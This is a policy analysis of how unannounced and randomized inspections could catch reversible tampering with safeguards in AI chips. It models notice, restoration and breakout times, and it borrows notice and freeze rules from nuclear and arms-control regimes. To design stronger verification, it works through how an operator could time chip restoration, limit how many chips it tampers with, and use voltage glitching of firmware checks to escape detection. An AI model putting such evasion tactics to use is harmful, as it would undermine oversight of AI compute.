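# Unannounced and randomized inspections against chip tampering that can be undone

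## What reversible tampering is and why a known inspection date fails to catch it

An unannounced inspection is a site visit that the operator is not warned about. A randomized inspection takes place on a date that the inspecting body draws by lot, so the operator cannot predict it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed sending inspectors to data centres, which house the thousands of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The inspectors would check that nobody has tampered with the controls inside the chips. Operators can undo some kinds of tampering before the inspectors arrive, so these are hard to catch if the operator knows the date of the visit.

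A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in safeguards that an outside party, such as a regulator, a foreign government or a treaty body, relies on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what these safeguards might do. Some would only report how much computation the chip has done, which other chips share its network, or where it is. Others would restrict the chip's use, by capping the number of chips that work together or by letting a chip run only while it holds a valid licence. According to the paper, working through hardware is appealing because chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate their supply, whereas anyone can duplicate data and algorithms.

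Much of the argument about inspecting governed chips concerns hardware that nobody has built yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

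The safeguards all leave the chip with the party under suspicion, its operator. It sits in the operator's building for years, and the operator's engineers can try to tamper with it as often as they like. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking compliance with rules on AI training, accepted the general view among hardware security researchers that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's protections. These include attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the chip is running, and the lock that stops the chip from loading firmware (its lowest-level software) without the manufacturer's signature. O'Gara and colleagues count resistance to physical attack, possibly by states, among the problems still to solve.

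### Lasting and reversible tampering

Some tampering leaves a permanent mark, such as a broken seal or a damaged package. Such tampering is a persistent violation, meaning that it stays detectable at every later inspection. Smuggling is usually persistent too, since a chip the operator has sold will be missing from every later count unless the operator gets it back.

Reversible tampering defeats a chip's safeguards in a way the operator can undo, so a later examination finds nothing. Some published attack hardware is removable, so the possibility is not purely hypothetical.

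For an inspection to find nothing, the operator must remove the device and also make sure the chip's own records look right. In Shavit's design, the chip saves a fingerprint of its memory at random moments, and his worked figures assume one every ten days on average. If an operator switched the logging off for sixty days, the record would show a gap that chance alone produces about once in 400 cases (e<sup>−6</sup>, or 0.25%), and an inspector could reasonably ask about it. The operator therefore also needs a way to account for the gap. Whether one exists will depend on designs that are not finished, but inspection planners should probably assume that a state could find one.

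### What the operator knows about the visit

A scheduled inspection is one whose date the operator knows well in advance. A short-notice inspection comes with a warning of hours or a few days, and an unannounced inspection comes with no warning before the inspectors reach the site. These categories depend on what the operator knows, not on whether the inspecting body sent notice. Inspections on the first Monday of every quarter are therefore scheduled even if no letter announces them, as are inspections whose dates for the year are drawn by lottery and published in January.

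Suppose that inspectors come every 1 June and that an operator needs seven days to restore its chips after tampering. The operator tampers with them on 2 June, runs them as it pleases until 24 May of the following year, then restores them and passes the inspection. Even if the week of restoration and the day of the visit count as time with working safeguards, the chips have spent about 98% of the year without them. Four visits a year on known dates would only reduce this to about 91%. Better instruments do not help, because there is no tampering left to detect on the day of the visit.

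Scheduled visits still catch persistent violations and operators who botch the restoration, and they interrupt the other violators' use for a week each time. An operator that wants a long forbidden training run may readily accept that interruption.

"Random inspection" can also mean that the inspecting body chooses which chips to check at random. Random sampling lets an inspector who has time to check only sixty chips learn something about a hundred thousand, while a random date keeps the operator from preparing. An inspection regime can use either without the other, and in the first detailed proposal for inspecting AI chips, the random element was the choice of chips.

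### What the early proposals assumed

Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. He assumed an opponent who would gain from breaking the rules but would do so only if it could still appear compliant. That description also fits anyone who would use reversible tampering. In his scheme, the chips log fingerprints of the model in their memory, the operator keeps records that explain each fingerprint, and governments track the chip supply so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

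Inspectors then examine a sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site where the operator sends the chips. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its log, and look for signs of physical tampering with the logging.

The size of the sample follows from a short piece of probability. Say that a fraction *q* of an operator's chips carry evidence of a violation and that inspectors draw *s* chips at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. To catch the violation with probability *p*, the inspectors therefore need

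*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

Shavit's own formula adds terms for the length of the training run and the chance that a given chip has logged anything. One of his examples is a run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, the run uses about 4% of them, and inspectors need to examine only about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of drawing an incriminating one. For a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year because the run uses so few chips.

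Such small samples are enough only if *q* stays the same until the inspectors arrive. Shavit had reason to expect this. He argued that most hardware attacks physically damage the chip in ways that an operator could hardly hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip's packaging shows signs of tampering. On that view, the inspection date matters little because the damage will still be there.

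Reversible tampering breaks the assumption that the evidence will still exist when inspectors arrive. Once the operator has restored its chips, *q* is zero, and the chance of finding only clean chips is (1 − 0)<sup>*s*</sup> = 1 for any *s*. Inspectors would learn no more about the tampering by examining all 100,000 chips that day than by examining 60.

Shavit recognized the timing problem in two narrower cases. He wanted each chip to save its fingerprints at random moments, because an operator who knew the moment could swap in a false model just beforehand. He also noted that an operator might delay installing the required firmware until shortly before an inspection, and he suggested making chips attest remotely, at an earlier date, that they had it. This should work against an ordinary company, but it is much less effective against an operator with the skill to undermine attestation, which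 is the kind of operator Shavit had introduced physical inspection to address.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states could verify an AI treaty that relied on mechanisms inside chips. He thought that checking whether the mechanisms were present and intact would presumably require inspections. He argued that states could adapt these from methods they had already accepted for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, with at least three layers of defence and at a direct cost no higher than roughly that of nuclear safeguards. He distinguished tampering with chips at known locations from diverting chips to secret sites. Reversible tampering is an example of the first problem.

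The nuclear precedent offers uncertain reassurance here. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but that record covers at most a few known attempts at serious violations. The most notable cause of failure in weaker systems was undeclared nuclear facilities. Neither finding is much evidence about whether inspectors would catch tampering at a declared site if the operator undid it before they arrived. Baker's optimism also depended on preparations, including a secure and affordable way to verify the hardware once inspectors have access. Such a method is necessary, but it will not reveal earlier tampering if the chips are clean on the day of the inspection.

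Newer work also relies on tampering leaving lasting traces. Ansari argues that governed chips should be tamper-evident but need not be tamper-proof, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. This seems sensible to ask of engineers, given how hard it is to keep a state out of a chip it owns, but inspectors must still arrive while the evidence is there.

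### The position in late 2026

No government or treaty body appears to inspect AI chips for tampering. The closest thing to a survey is Ansari's from April 2026, which covers the European Union's AI Act, a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary approach. Ansari found that all three relied on developers' own reports of computing power and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. International proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation.

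The closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that targets smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In June, the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

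The push to add the chip restrictions to the defence bill grew in November, when a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House backed the addition. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people close to the talks, who said that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the measure on 3 December. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The same people told Eastland that the changes to the measure were minimal, so the June text is a reasonable guide to what may become law.

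Under Huizenga's June text the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export. The mechanism has to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Secretary could choose among several kinds:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations, by a company the Secretary accepts as reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
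- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- other mechanisms that demonstrate the same thing with significant confidence

On-site visits are therefore one of several options, and an auditor making them would check that chips are where they should be. A chip with defeated safeguards could pass if it were at its approved address. The text also excludes chips inside the United States and gives the Secretary no mandate to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a remote off-switch. This rules out most safeguards that restrict chips but leaves those that report on them.

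The Chip Security Act's wording on inspection dates is also loose. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company that knows the date can move incriminating items off-site before the auditors come. The objection is sound, and it applies even more strongly to tampering that an operator can undo without moving anything. But as Rehman concedes, "periodic" does not forbid random dates either, so the Commerce Department could write them into its rules without any change to the Act.

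The bill still addresses tampering, but more weakly than before. In the March version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department's final rule had to include a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism failed to confirm, including cases with evidence of tampering. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include that duty. The Secretary would also have to assess methods of preventing tampering and estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale, within two years of enactment. The listed items do not include the time an operator would need to undo the tampering, and without that figure nobody can determine how much notice of an inspection would give the operator time to do so.

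## Writing down the times that decide whether a visit finds anything

A visit can catch reversible tampering only if inspectors start examining the chips before the operator has finished restoring them. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) used game theory to plan inspections of two German nuclear facilities, but they left this question out. They noted that modelling the difference between a short-notice visit and an unannounced one would require assumptions about what an operator can camouflage during the notice period, which went beyond their study. The omission probably mattered little for the spent fuel store, where inspectors mainly look for broken seals, but the outcome of an inspection for reversible tampering depends on those assumptions.

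An inspection planner needs to estimate four times:

- **Set-up time:** how long the operator needs to tamper with its chips before it can use them.
- **Restoration time (*r*):** how long the operator needs to return all the tampered chips to a state that passes examination.
- **Notice time (*n*):** how long passes between the operator learning of a visit, by whatever route, and the inspectors examining the first chip.
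- **Breakout time (*T*):** how long the tampered chips must run to deliver what the operator wants, such as a forbidden training run.

Notice time is never quite zero. Even unannounced inspectors have to get through the gate and reach the right hall, and the operator can use that time.

In an illustrative case, a data centre has 10,000 governed chips. The operator tampers with 2,000 of them and can set up or restore 50 an hour, so set-up and restoration take 40 hours each. Its forbidden training run needs 60 days on those 2,000 chips. The figures make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real chip.

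### Visits on known dates

Suppose that inspectors come every 30 days and the operator knows the dates. It starts tampering as soon as they leave, which Avenhaus and Krieger also assume in one of their calculations because it is the worst case for the inspector. It then stops 40 hours before the next visit and restores everything. Of the 720 hours between visits, set-up and restoration take 80, which leaves 640 hours, or about 89%, for the forbidden run. In general, the usable share is

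1 − (set-up time + *r*) / (time between visits).

Every chip is clean on the day of the visit, so the chance of detection is zero. The operator loses all its running time only if visits come at least once every 80 hours.

A 60-day run does not fit between two of these visits, but the operator can save the partly trained model and resume later. The first two intervals provide 1,280 of the 1,440 hours the run needs, and the operator completes the rest early in the third. The operator has finished the run and has clean chips again 70 days after starting. Without inspections this would have taken about 63 days, so the visits cause a delay of about a week.

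### Visits on random dates

Suppose the inspecting body picks the dates at random, and the operator learns of each visit *n* hours ahead. The operator doesn't need to know the schedule, because it can run the tampered chips until it hears of a visit and then start restoring them.

If *r* is no longer than *n*, the operator restores the last chip before the inspectors examine the first one, so the chance of detection is again zero, however unpredictable the dates are. With 48 hours' notice, the operator in the example finishes with eight hours to spare, though each visit still interrupts its run.

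If *r* is longer than *n*, some chips are still in their tampered state when the examination begins, so the visit can succeed. To see how much the notice helps the operator, leave the set-up period aside and start the clock when the forbidden run begins. The run ends at time *T*, and the operator finishes restoring the chips at *T* + *r*. A visit with no notice could find tampering at any moment in that period. With notice *n*, the inspectors find nothing if they give notice later than *T* + *r* − *n*, because the operator is already restoring the chips and will finish before they start. Any earlier notice leads to an examination while some chips are still tampered with. The period in which a notice endangers the operator is therefore

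*T* + *r* − *n*.

In the example, 24 hours' notice shortens this period by less than 2%, from 1,480 hours to 1,456. A notice period shorter than *r* therefore makes little difference to how long the operator is at risk, but it has more effect on how many tampered chips are left to find.

### How many tampered chips a sample will catch

The reasoning behind Shavit's sample sizes applies here too, except that the number of incriminating chips now falls while the inspectors are on their way. If *M* of the *N* chips are still tampered with when the inspectors begin, and they examine *m* chips chosen at random, the detection probability of the visit is

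*d* = 1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

In the example, *M* is 2,000 − 50*n* until it reaches zero at 40 hours.

The formula treats each draw as independent, although inspectors would not examine the same chip twice. Avenhaus and Krieger give the exact version for sampling without replacement. With 50 chips drawn from 10,000, the two formulas differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

A real examination will also miss some tampering. If it recognises a tampered chip with probability *e*, *e* × *M*/*N* replaces *M*/*N* in the formula. The table shows the chance of detection when inspectors examine 50 chips.

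| Notice | Tampered chips left | Perfect test | Test that recognises half | Test that recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,900 | nearly 100% | 99% | 86% |
| 24 hours | 800 | 98.5% | 87% | 55% |
| 36 hours | 200 | 64% | 39% | 18% |
| 48 hours | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a perfect test, the first 24 hours of notice barely reduce the inspectors' chance of detecting tampering, because 800 tampered chips remain and 50 draws are still likely to include at least one. The next 16 hours reduce that chance to zero.

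Inspectors can make up for a mediocre test by examining more chips, but only if the test's misses are independent across chips. The test may be unable to recognise the operator's technique, and then it would miss every tampered chip. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this and the test is otherwise perfect. A visit at 24 hours' notice then has a 49% chance of detection, and no sample size can raise it above 50%. An operator would probably use the same technique on all 2,000 chips, so this kind of failure seems a more serious worry than occasional misses.

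The table also assumes that the operator does not know which chips the inspectors will choose. If the inspectors sent the list with the notice, the operator would need to restore only the tampered chips on it. On average there would be ten, and restoring them would take 12 minutes.

The operator must also stop restoring chips when the examination begins. Avenhaus and Krieger allow about five minutes to check one seal in a nuclear store. At that pace, checking 50 chips would take more than four hours, and the operator could restore another 200 in that time. For a visit at 36 hours' notice, those extra restorations would cut the chance of detection from 64% to about 39%, even with a perfect test.

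Finally, the operator decides how many chips to tamper with. The 60-day run on 2,000 chips takes 120,000 chip-days of work. An operator that expects 24 hours' notice can limit itself to 1,200 chips, the most it can restore in that time. The run then takes 100 days, assuming that it works as efficiently on fewer chips, and the chance of detection drops from 98.5% to zero. The 98.5% therefore applies only to an operator that is unwilling to wait the extra 40 days. With two hours' notice, the operator could safely tamper with only 100 chips, and the same run would take more than three years. Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two deprives a patient operator of this option, although the cut looks almost pointless in the table.

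### What is known about restoration time

A non-exhaustive search found no measured restoration times for AI chips, but published work suggests which designs would be quick to restore.

Firmware tampering may be among the quickest kinds to undo. *Part II* of a study of safeguards for AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on the mechanism that keeps unapproved firmware off a chip. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the manufacturer's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. To undo this, an operator might only have to reload the original firmware, restart the chip and remove any extra equipment. The operator could probably restart many chips at once, so *r* might be hours or even minutes. This is an inference from how the attack works, and nobody appears to have timed the reversal on a large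 cluster.

Safeguards in replaceable parts raise a similar concern. Petrie and Aarne see promise in building them into the network card, because this could work with existing chips, without waiting for a new design. They acknowledge that added hardware may be easier to separate from the chip than built-in hardware. An operator who can swap a card can also keep the original and put it back before a visit, which may take less time than restoring other safeguards.

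A sealed enclosure around the hardware could slow the operator down, but how much depends on its size. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to a whole rack or more, and note that an attacker who defeats a large one gains access to many chips. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, the operator in the example would have to open and repair only 28 enclosures to tamper with 2,000 chips and restore them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate, and the time per device is presumably just as uncertain.

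Other designs would make restoration very slow or impossible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. An attacker who tried to edit them would have to make thousands of precise changes per chip, which the paper expects would make a large-scale attack extremely complex. This is the designers' claim rather than a test result, and it concerns setting up the tampering more than undoing it, though microscopic edits would presumably be hard to reverse too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that destroys the chip inside if anyone breaks it open, so an operator could not restore the chip. It rates the enclosure's feasibility as medium and gives a timescale of one to five years.

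Some evidence also suggests that organised hardware work can be fast. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. They give no hourly rate, and the workers were converting cards, not restoring them. Still, 50 chips an hour does not look like an upper limit for a state or a large company. O'Gara and colleagues also say that existing protections against tampering have not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips, so even the engineers who build them may not know how long restoration would take.

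### What is known about breakout time

Breakout time is easier to estimate because it is mostly arithmetic. It equals the number of operations the forbidden run needs divided by the number the tampered chips perform per day. Shavit estimates that an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 2,000 of them running for 60 days perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari notes that this is the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A *T* of 60 days is therefore reasonable for a run that just reaches that threshold.

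However, Shavit assumes that every chip runs at full capacity throughout. At 40% of capacity, the run would take 150 days. With chips three times as fast, it would take 20 days at full capacity.

Planners also need to decide what goal to assume for the violator. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. An operator who wants to match those models will need more and more computation, while one who only wants to exceed a fixed threshold will need less time with each generation of chips.

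Better training methods could also shorten *T*, and AI systems might speed up the search for them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists breakout times among its open questions, meaning how quickly countries could resume AI development after agreeing to roll it back. This is broader than the time a single run takes. The agenda warns that these times may be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. In that case, an estimate of *T* based on past training runs could be far too long.

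A violator could also build a secret data centre instead of tampering with chips at a declared one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He uses the figure to suggest how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty, so it is not a measurement of *T*. But it suggests that an operator with chips already in place could finish the 60-day run before a new data centre was ready, which is a reason to inspect declared sites carefully.

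Nuclear inspectors have firmer figures. The IAEA bases its detection targets on "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these targets range from seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium or plutonium to three months for spent reactor fuel. They depend on the material's physical and chemical form, which changes far less from year to year than the speed of AI chips, so anyone who sets a similar target for AI chips will have to revise it regularly.

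### Why to plan for the fastest plausible restoration

Suppose that inspectors believe the operator can restore 50 chips an hour. They give 24 hours' notice, examine 50 chips with a perfect test, and expect a 98.5% chance of detection. If the operator can actually restore 75 an hour, only 200 tampered chips remain and the chance is 64%. If it can restore 100 an hour, it finishes in 20 hours and the chance is zero. Overestimating the rate matters much less. If the operator can restore only 25 an hour, the chance of detection rises from 98.5% to nearly 100%.

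This is why an average is a poor basis for planning. Suppose the inspectors think rates of 25 and 100 chips an hour are equally likely. The restoration time is then either 80 hours or 20, with an average of 50. A planner who used the average would expect a visit with 24 hours' notice to have a more than 99% chance of detecting tampering. The actual chance is about 50%, because at the faster rate the operator restores every chip in time.

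Inspectors would not necessarily correct the mistake with experience, because a visit ends with a clean result whether the operator is honest or has restored its chips in time. After ten such visits, they may feel more confident in their estimate of *r*, even though they have learned nothing about it.

The operator can also shorten *r* by hiring more technicians, rehearsing the work, and choosing a kind of tampering that it can undo on many chips at once. The fastest plausible restoration therefore means the fastest that a well-staffed, practised team could manage, rather than an ordinary maintenance crew. The most direct way to estimate it would be a timed exercise in which engineers tamper with real chips, restore them and submit them for examination. This would only show that restoration can be at least that fast, so a cautious planner would allow for faster restoration.

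For some safeguards, this approach may well lead to absurdly short notice, since somebody can always imagine a faster restoration. If the operator can restore every chip in half an hour and inspectors need two hours to get from the gate to the first chip, an unannounced visit fails as completely as one on a known date. It is better to find this out before building an inspection regime around such visits, because the regime would then need something else, such as records that remain after the chips are restored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more drastic fallback, in which owners would have to switch off their chips if the available methods could not give enough assurance about how the chips were being used. Inspectors or other approved means would continually verify that the chips stayed off.

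## Setting notice and access rules so that chips cannot be restored first

If an operator needs *r* hours to restore its chips, the inspecting body can begin the examination less than *r* hours after the operator learns of the visit. Alternatively, it can give longer notice but forbid work on the chips in the meantime and record whether anyone does any. Nuclear and arms control inspectors have used both approaches. Negotiators chose those intervals for uranium and missiles, so the intervals need checking before anyone applies them to chips.

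### Notice in nuclear safeguards

Paragraph 83 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) sets notice periods for routine inspections. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week everywhere else. The notice names the inspectors, the facilities and the period of the visit.

Paragraph 84 allows the agency to make some of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". This is a useful precedent, but the agency must also, whenever practicable, tell the state its general programme of announced and unannounced inspections, including the general periods in which it expects to make them. A chip regime should not copy this condition, because an operator who heard that unannounced visits would fall between April and June could run tampered chips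 for the other nine months.

Routine administrative steps can also undermine surprise. Under the model agreement, the state approves each inspector in advance and issues visas where it requires them, so a visa application may reveal an unannounced visit. Credential checks can also delay inspectors at the gate. An archived rule of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, forbids a site from admitting an IAEA inspector until the NRC has confirmed the inspector's credentials. A chip regime could avoid both problems by issuing long-term visas and giving every site a list of approved inspectors in advance.

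The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, sets shorter notice periods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give 24 hours' notice before going to a location outside the sites a state has declared. For certain inspections of declared facilities, the agency must give two hours' notice, or less "in exceptional circumstances". The IAEA counted 141 states with a protocol in force in March 2023.

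The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that the two-hour rule applies when inspectors ask to see another place on a site in conjunction with an inspection or a check of the site's design. The operator may have known about that visit for a day or a week, so two hours is the real notice time only if the visit was unannounced.

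Notice also serves a legitimate purpose by giving the site time to protect its secrets. Rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let a site use the time before an Additional Protocol visit to identify export-controlled technology and national security information, with help from a government advance team if it wants one. A data centre would want to protect its customers' data and the trained weights of its AI models. It could prepare a plan for this when it joins the regime and keep it ready, so it would have no good claim to a day's notice before every visit.

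Inspections of uranium enrichment plants show how to match the notice period to the time needed to undo a violation. An operator could re-pipe a plant's linked centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium, then restore the original piping. In the early 1980s, several countries with an interest in centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, up to a set number of times a year. The delay gives the operator time to hide sensitive equipment but presumably not enough to undo the piping changes. In 2023, inspectors who arrived unannounced at Iran's Fordow plant found an undeclared change to the connections between centrifuges.

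### Notice under surveillance

The IAEA is willing to give notice even of a random inspection where surveillance covers the notice period. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a scheme the agency proposed to the German government in 2010 for stores of spent nuclear fuel. Each store would have one planned inventory check a year and a 20% chance of one further inspection, on a date the agency chose, with 24 hours' notice. On arrival, the inspector would review the surveillance records for any undeclared activity since the notification.

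If the surveillance works, the inspectors find the store as it was when they gave notice. The visit is then as likely to catch a violation as one without notice, and the operator still gets a day to arrange escorts. In the running example, 48 hours' notice lets the operator restore all 2,000 tampered chips. If a reliable record showed every restoration, the operator could not use that time to hide the tampering.

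Spent fuel is easy to monitor, however. A loaded cask is huge, nobody needs to touch it for years, and the largest German store has at most 192 storage positions. A camera would almost certainly record anyone opening a cask. But an engineer can reload a chip's firmware from a keyboard, perhaps in another building, and a camera in the chip hall would show nothing unusual. Surveillance of a data centre therefore has to cover commands sent to the chips as well as people.

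### Freezing a site once the inspectors name it

The protocol to New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, required at least 32 hours' notice before an inspection team landed, but the inspectors did not have to say which base they would visit until after they arrived. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave them up to four hours to choose, and the host then had up to 24 hours to take them there. Within about an hour of the choice, the host had to freeze the site by imposing "pre-inspection restrictions", which stopped it from removing missiles or anything large enough to hide one.

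The annex also gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier that the host could not change. Inspectors could read the identifiers of the undeployed missiles that were on the site when the restrictions began. This fixed the list of items to account for at that moment, so the host gained nothing by moving a missile while the inspectors were traveling to the site.

Where a base had several inspection sites joined by roads, the freeze exempted any container or vehicle on those roads until it reached the site under inspection. This gap may be tolerable for missiles, which satellites can watch. On a data centre campus, the equivalent would be a van full of chips between two buildings or a repair workshop across the street, and a chip regime should cover both.

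A freeze on movement would not be enough for chips, because the operator can restore them without moving them. But it would be useful to borrow the rule that breaking the freeze is itself a violation. Inspectors who can prove that staff worked on a rack after the notice then don't also have to prove what they did to it.

New START is no longer in force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2017) records that the two countries extended it in 2021 until 5 February 2026, and the treaty permitted only one extension. Its inspections had ended years earlier, for reasons relevant to the discussion of refusal below.

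### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a place where it suspects a violation, and the host has no right to refuse. However, the host learns of the request at least 12 hours before the team lands. If it disputes the boundary of the area to be inspected, it can delay access within that boundary for up to 108 hours after the landing, which brings the total to 120 hours. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start logging vehicles that leave the area, but work inside can continue.

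A five-day delay may be acceptable when inspecting a chemical plant, since residues can survive a clean-up and large equipment is hard to remove unseen. The same delay would defeat a chip inspection unless restoring the chips took most of a week.

The convention also provides for "managed access", which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computer systems. Allowing log-offs in a data centre would be a serious mistake, because some tampering may exist only in a chip's working memory and vanish when the machine restarts. Managed access for chips should let the operator cover screens and block inspectors from reading model weights, but forbid restarts, log-offs and memory wipes until the examination is over.

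Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*, the government passes on notice of a routine chemical inspection to the site's owner within six hours if it can, but for a challenge inspection it chooses when to tell the owner. An inspecting body that trusts the government and suspects only the company can likewise give the government a day's notice and the company none. This does not help when the government is the suspected violator.

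### What an operator could undo in each interval

The table applies these rules to the running example, in which the operator restores 50 chips an hour and the forbidden run needs 120,000 chip-days. It counts the minimum notice plus the longest delay the host may add. For New START, it assumes that inspectors name the site on landing and that the freeze, an hour later, stops all work on chips. The last column assumes that the operator tampers with only as many chips as it can restore in time.

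| Rule | Warning | Chips the operator can restore | Length of a run it can always hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced access at enrichment plants | 2 hours | 100 | 1,200 days |
| Additional Protocol, most locations | 24 hours | 1,200 | 100 days |
| New START, with the freeze extended to servicing | 33 hours | 1,650 | 73 days |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 120 hours | 6,000 | 20 days |
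| IAEA model agreement, most routine inspections | 168 hours | 8,400 | 14 days |

Only the two-hour rule seriously limits how many chips the operator can restore before an inspection, and only if restoration is slow. If the operator could reload firmware on every chip at once, it might restore all 10,000 within two hours, and no rule in the table would work without surveillance.

The New START row also shows a weakness in freezes that begin when inspectors name the site. Russia and the United States each had many bases, so 32 hours' notice of an inspection gave the host little idea which base inspectors would visit. A country with only three large data centres could start restoring chips at all three as soon as it heard that a team was coming. The freeze should therefore begin at every candidate site as soon as anyone in the country receives notice of an inspection. Without a freeze, the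 New START timetable would allow 56 hours of work, enough to restore 2,800 chips.

### A freeze order for a data centre

A freeze order could apply to the whole site from the moment of notice. Staff would leave every governed chip where it is, including spares and chips awaiting repair. They would not open racks, swap cards, restart machines or load firmware. Jobs already running could continue, which would limit disruption and preserve the evidence in memory.

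Physical repairs are rare enough that a short ban on them would cause little disruption. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so a 48-hour freeze would delay a replacement only about one time in four. The rate is based on roughly five replacements a year. It also excludes restarts and software updates, which are much more common, so freezing those would be more disruptive.

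Chips are replaced so rarely that 2,000 replacements would be about 44 years' worth, so an operator who restores 2,000 chips by hand can't easily pass this off as maintenance. Inspectors who can count how often staff open the racks would have a good chance of noticing a restoration, even if every opening came with a plausible repair ticket.

The operator has to carry out the freeze but is also the party suspected of tampering, so someone else has to check it. As soon as it receives notice, the site could send the inspecting body a signed list of every chip's serial number and location. Cameras would cover the racks, and a recorder on the management network, which engineers use to restart machines and install firmware, would capture any forbidden command.

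Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras for checking where chips are, and their suggestions for securing those cameras are useful here too. Each camera should sit in another camera's field of view, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other. Each should also hold a cryptographic certificate, which lets the auditor confirm that the footage came from that device. They warn that an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated video, and suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. An operator would then have to fool several independent systems at once.

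### Reaching the racks quickly

Inspectors should choose the racks after they arrive and name them one at a time, because a list sent with the notice would show the operator which chips to restore. The model agreement lets the state send escorts as long as they do not delay the inspectors. A chip regime could set a time limit, such as 15 minutes to get from the gate to the first named rack.

A request for documents can defeat such a rule by revealing that an inspection is coming. Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced visits, but their procedure for on-site inspections begins with a document review, for which the company uploads its inventory and rack map and names every employee who will accompany the inspectors. Sites can avoid this warning by keeping the documents up to date all year and letting inspectors consult the latest version without asking.

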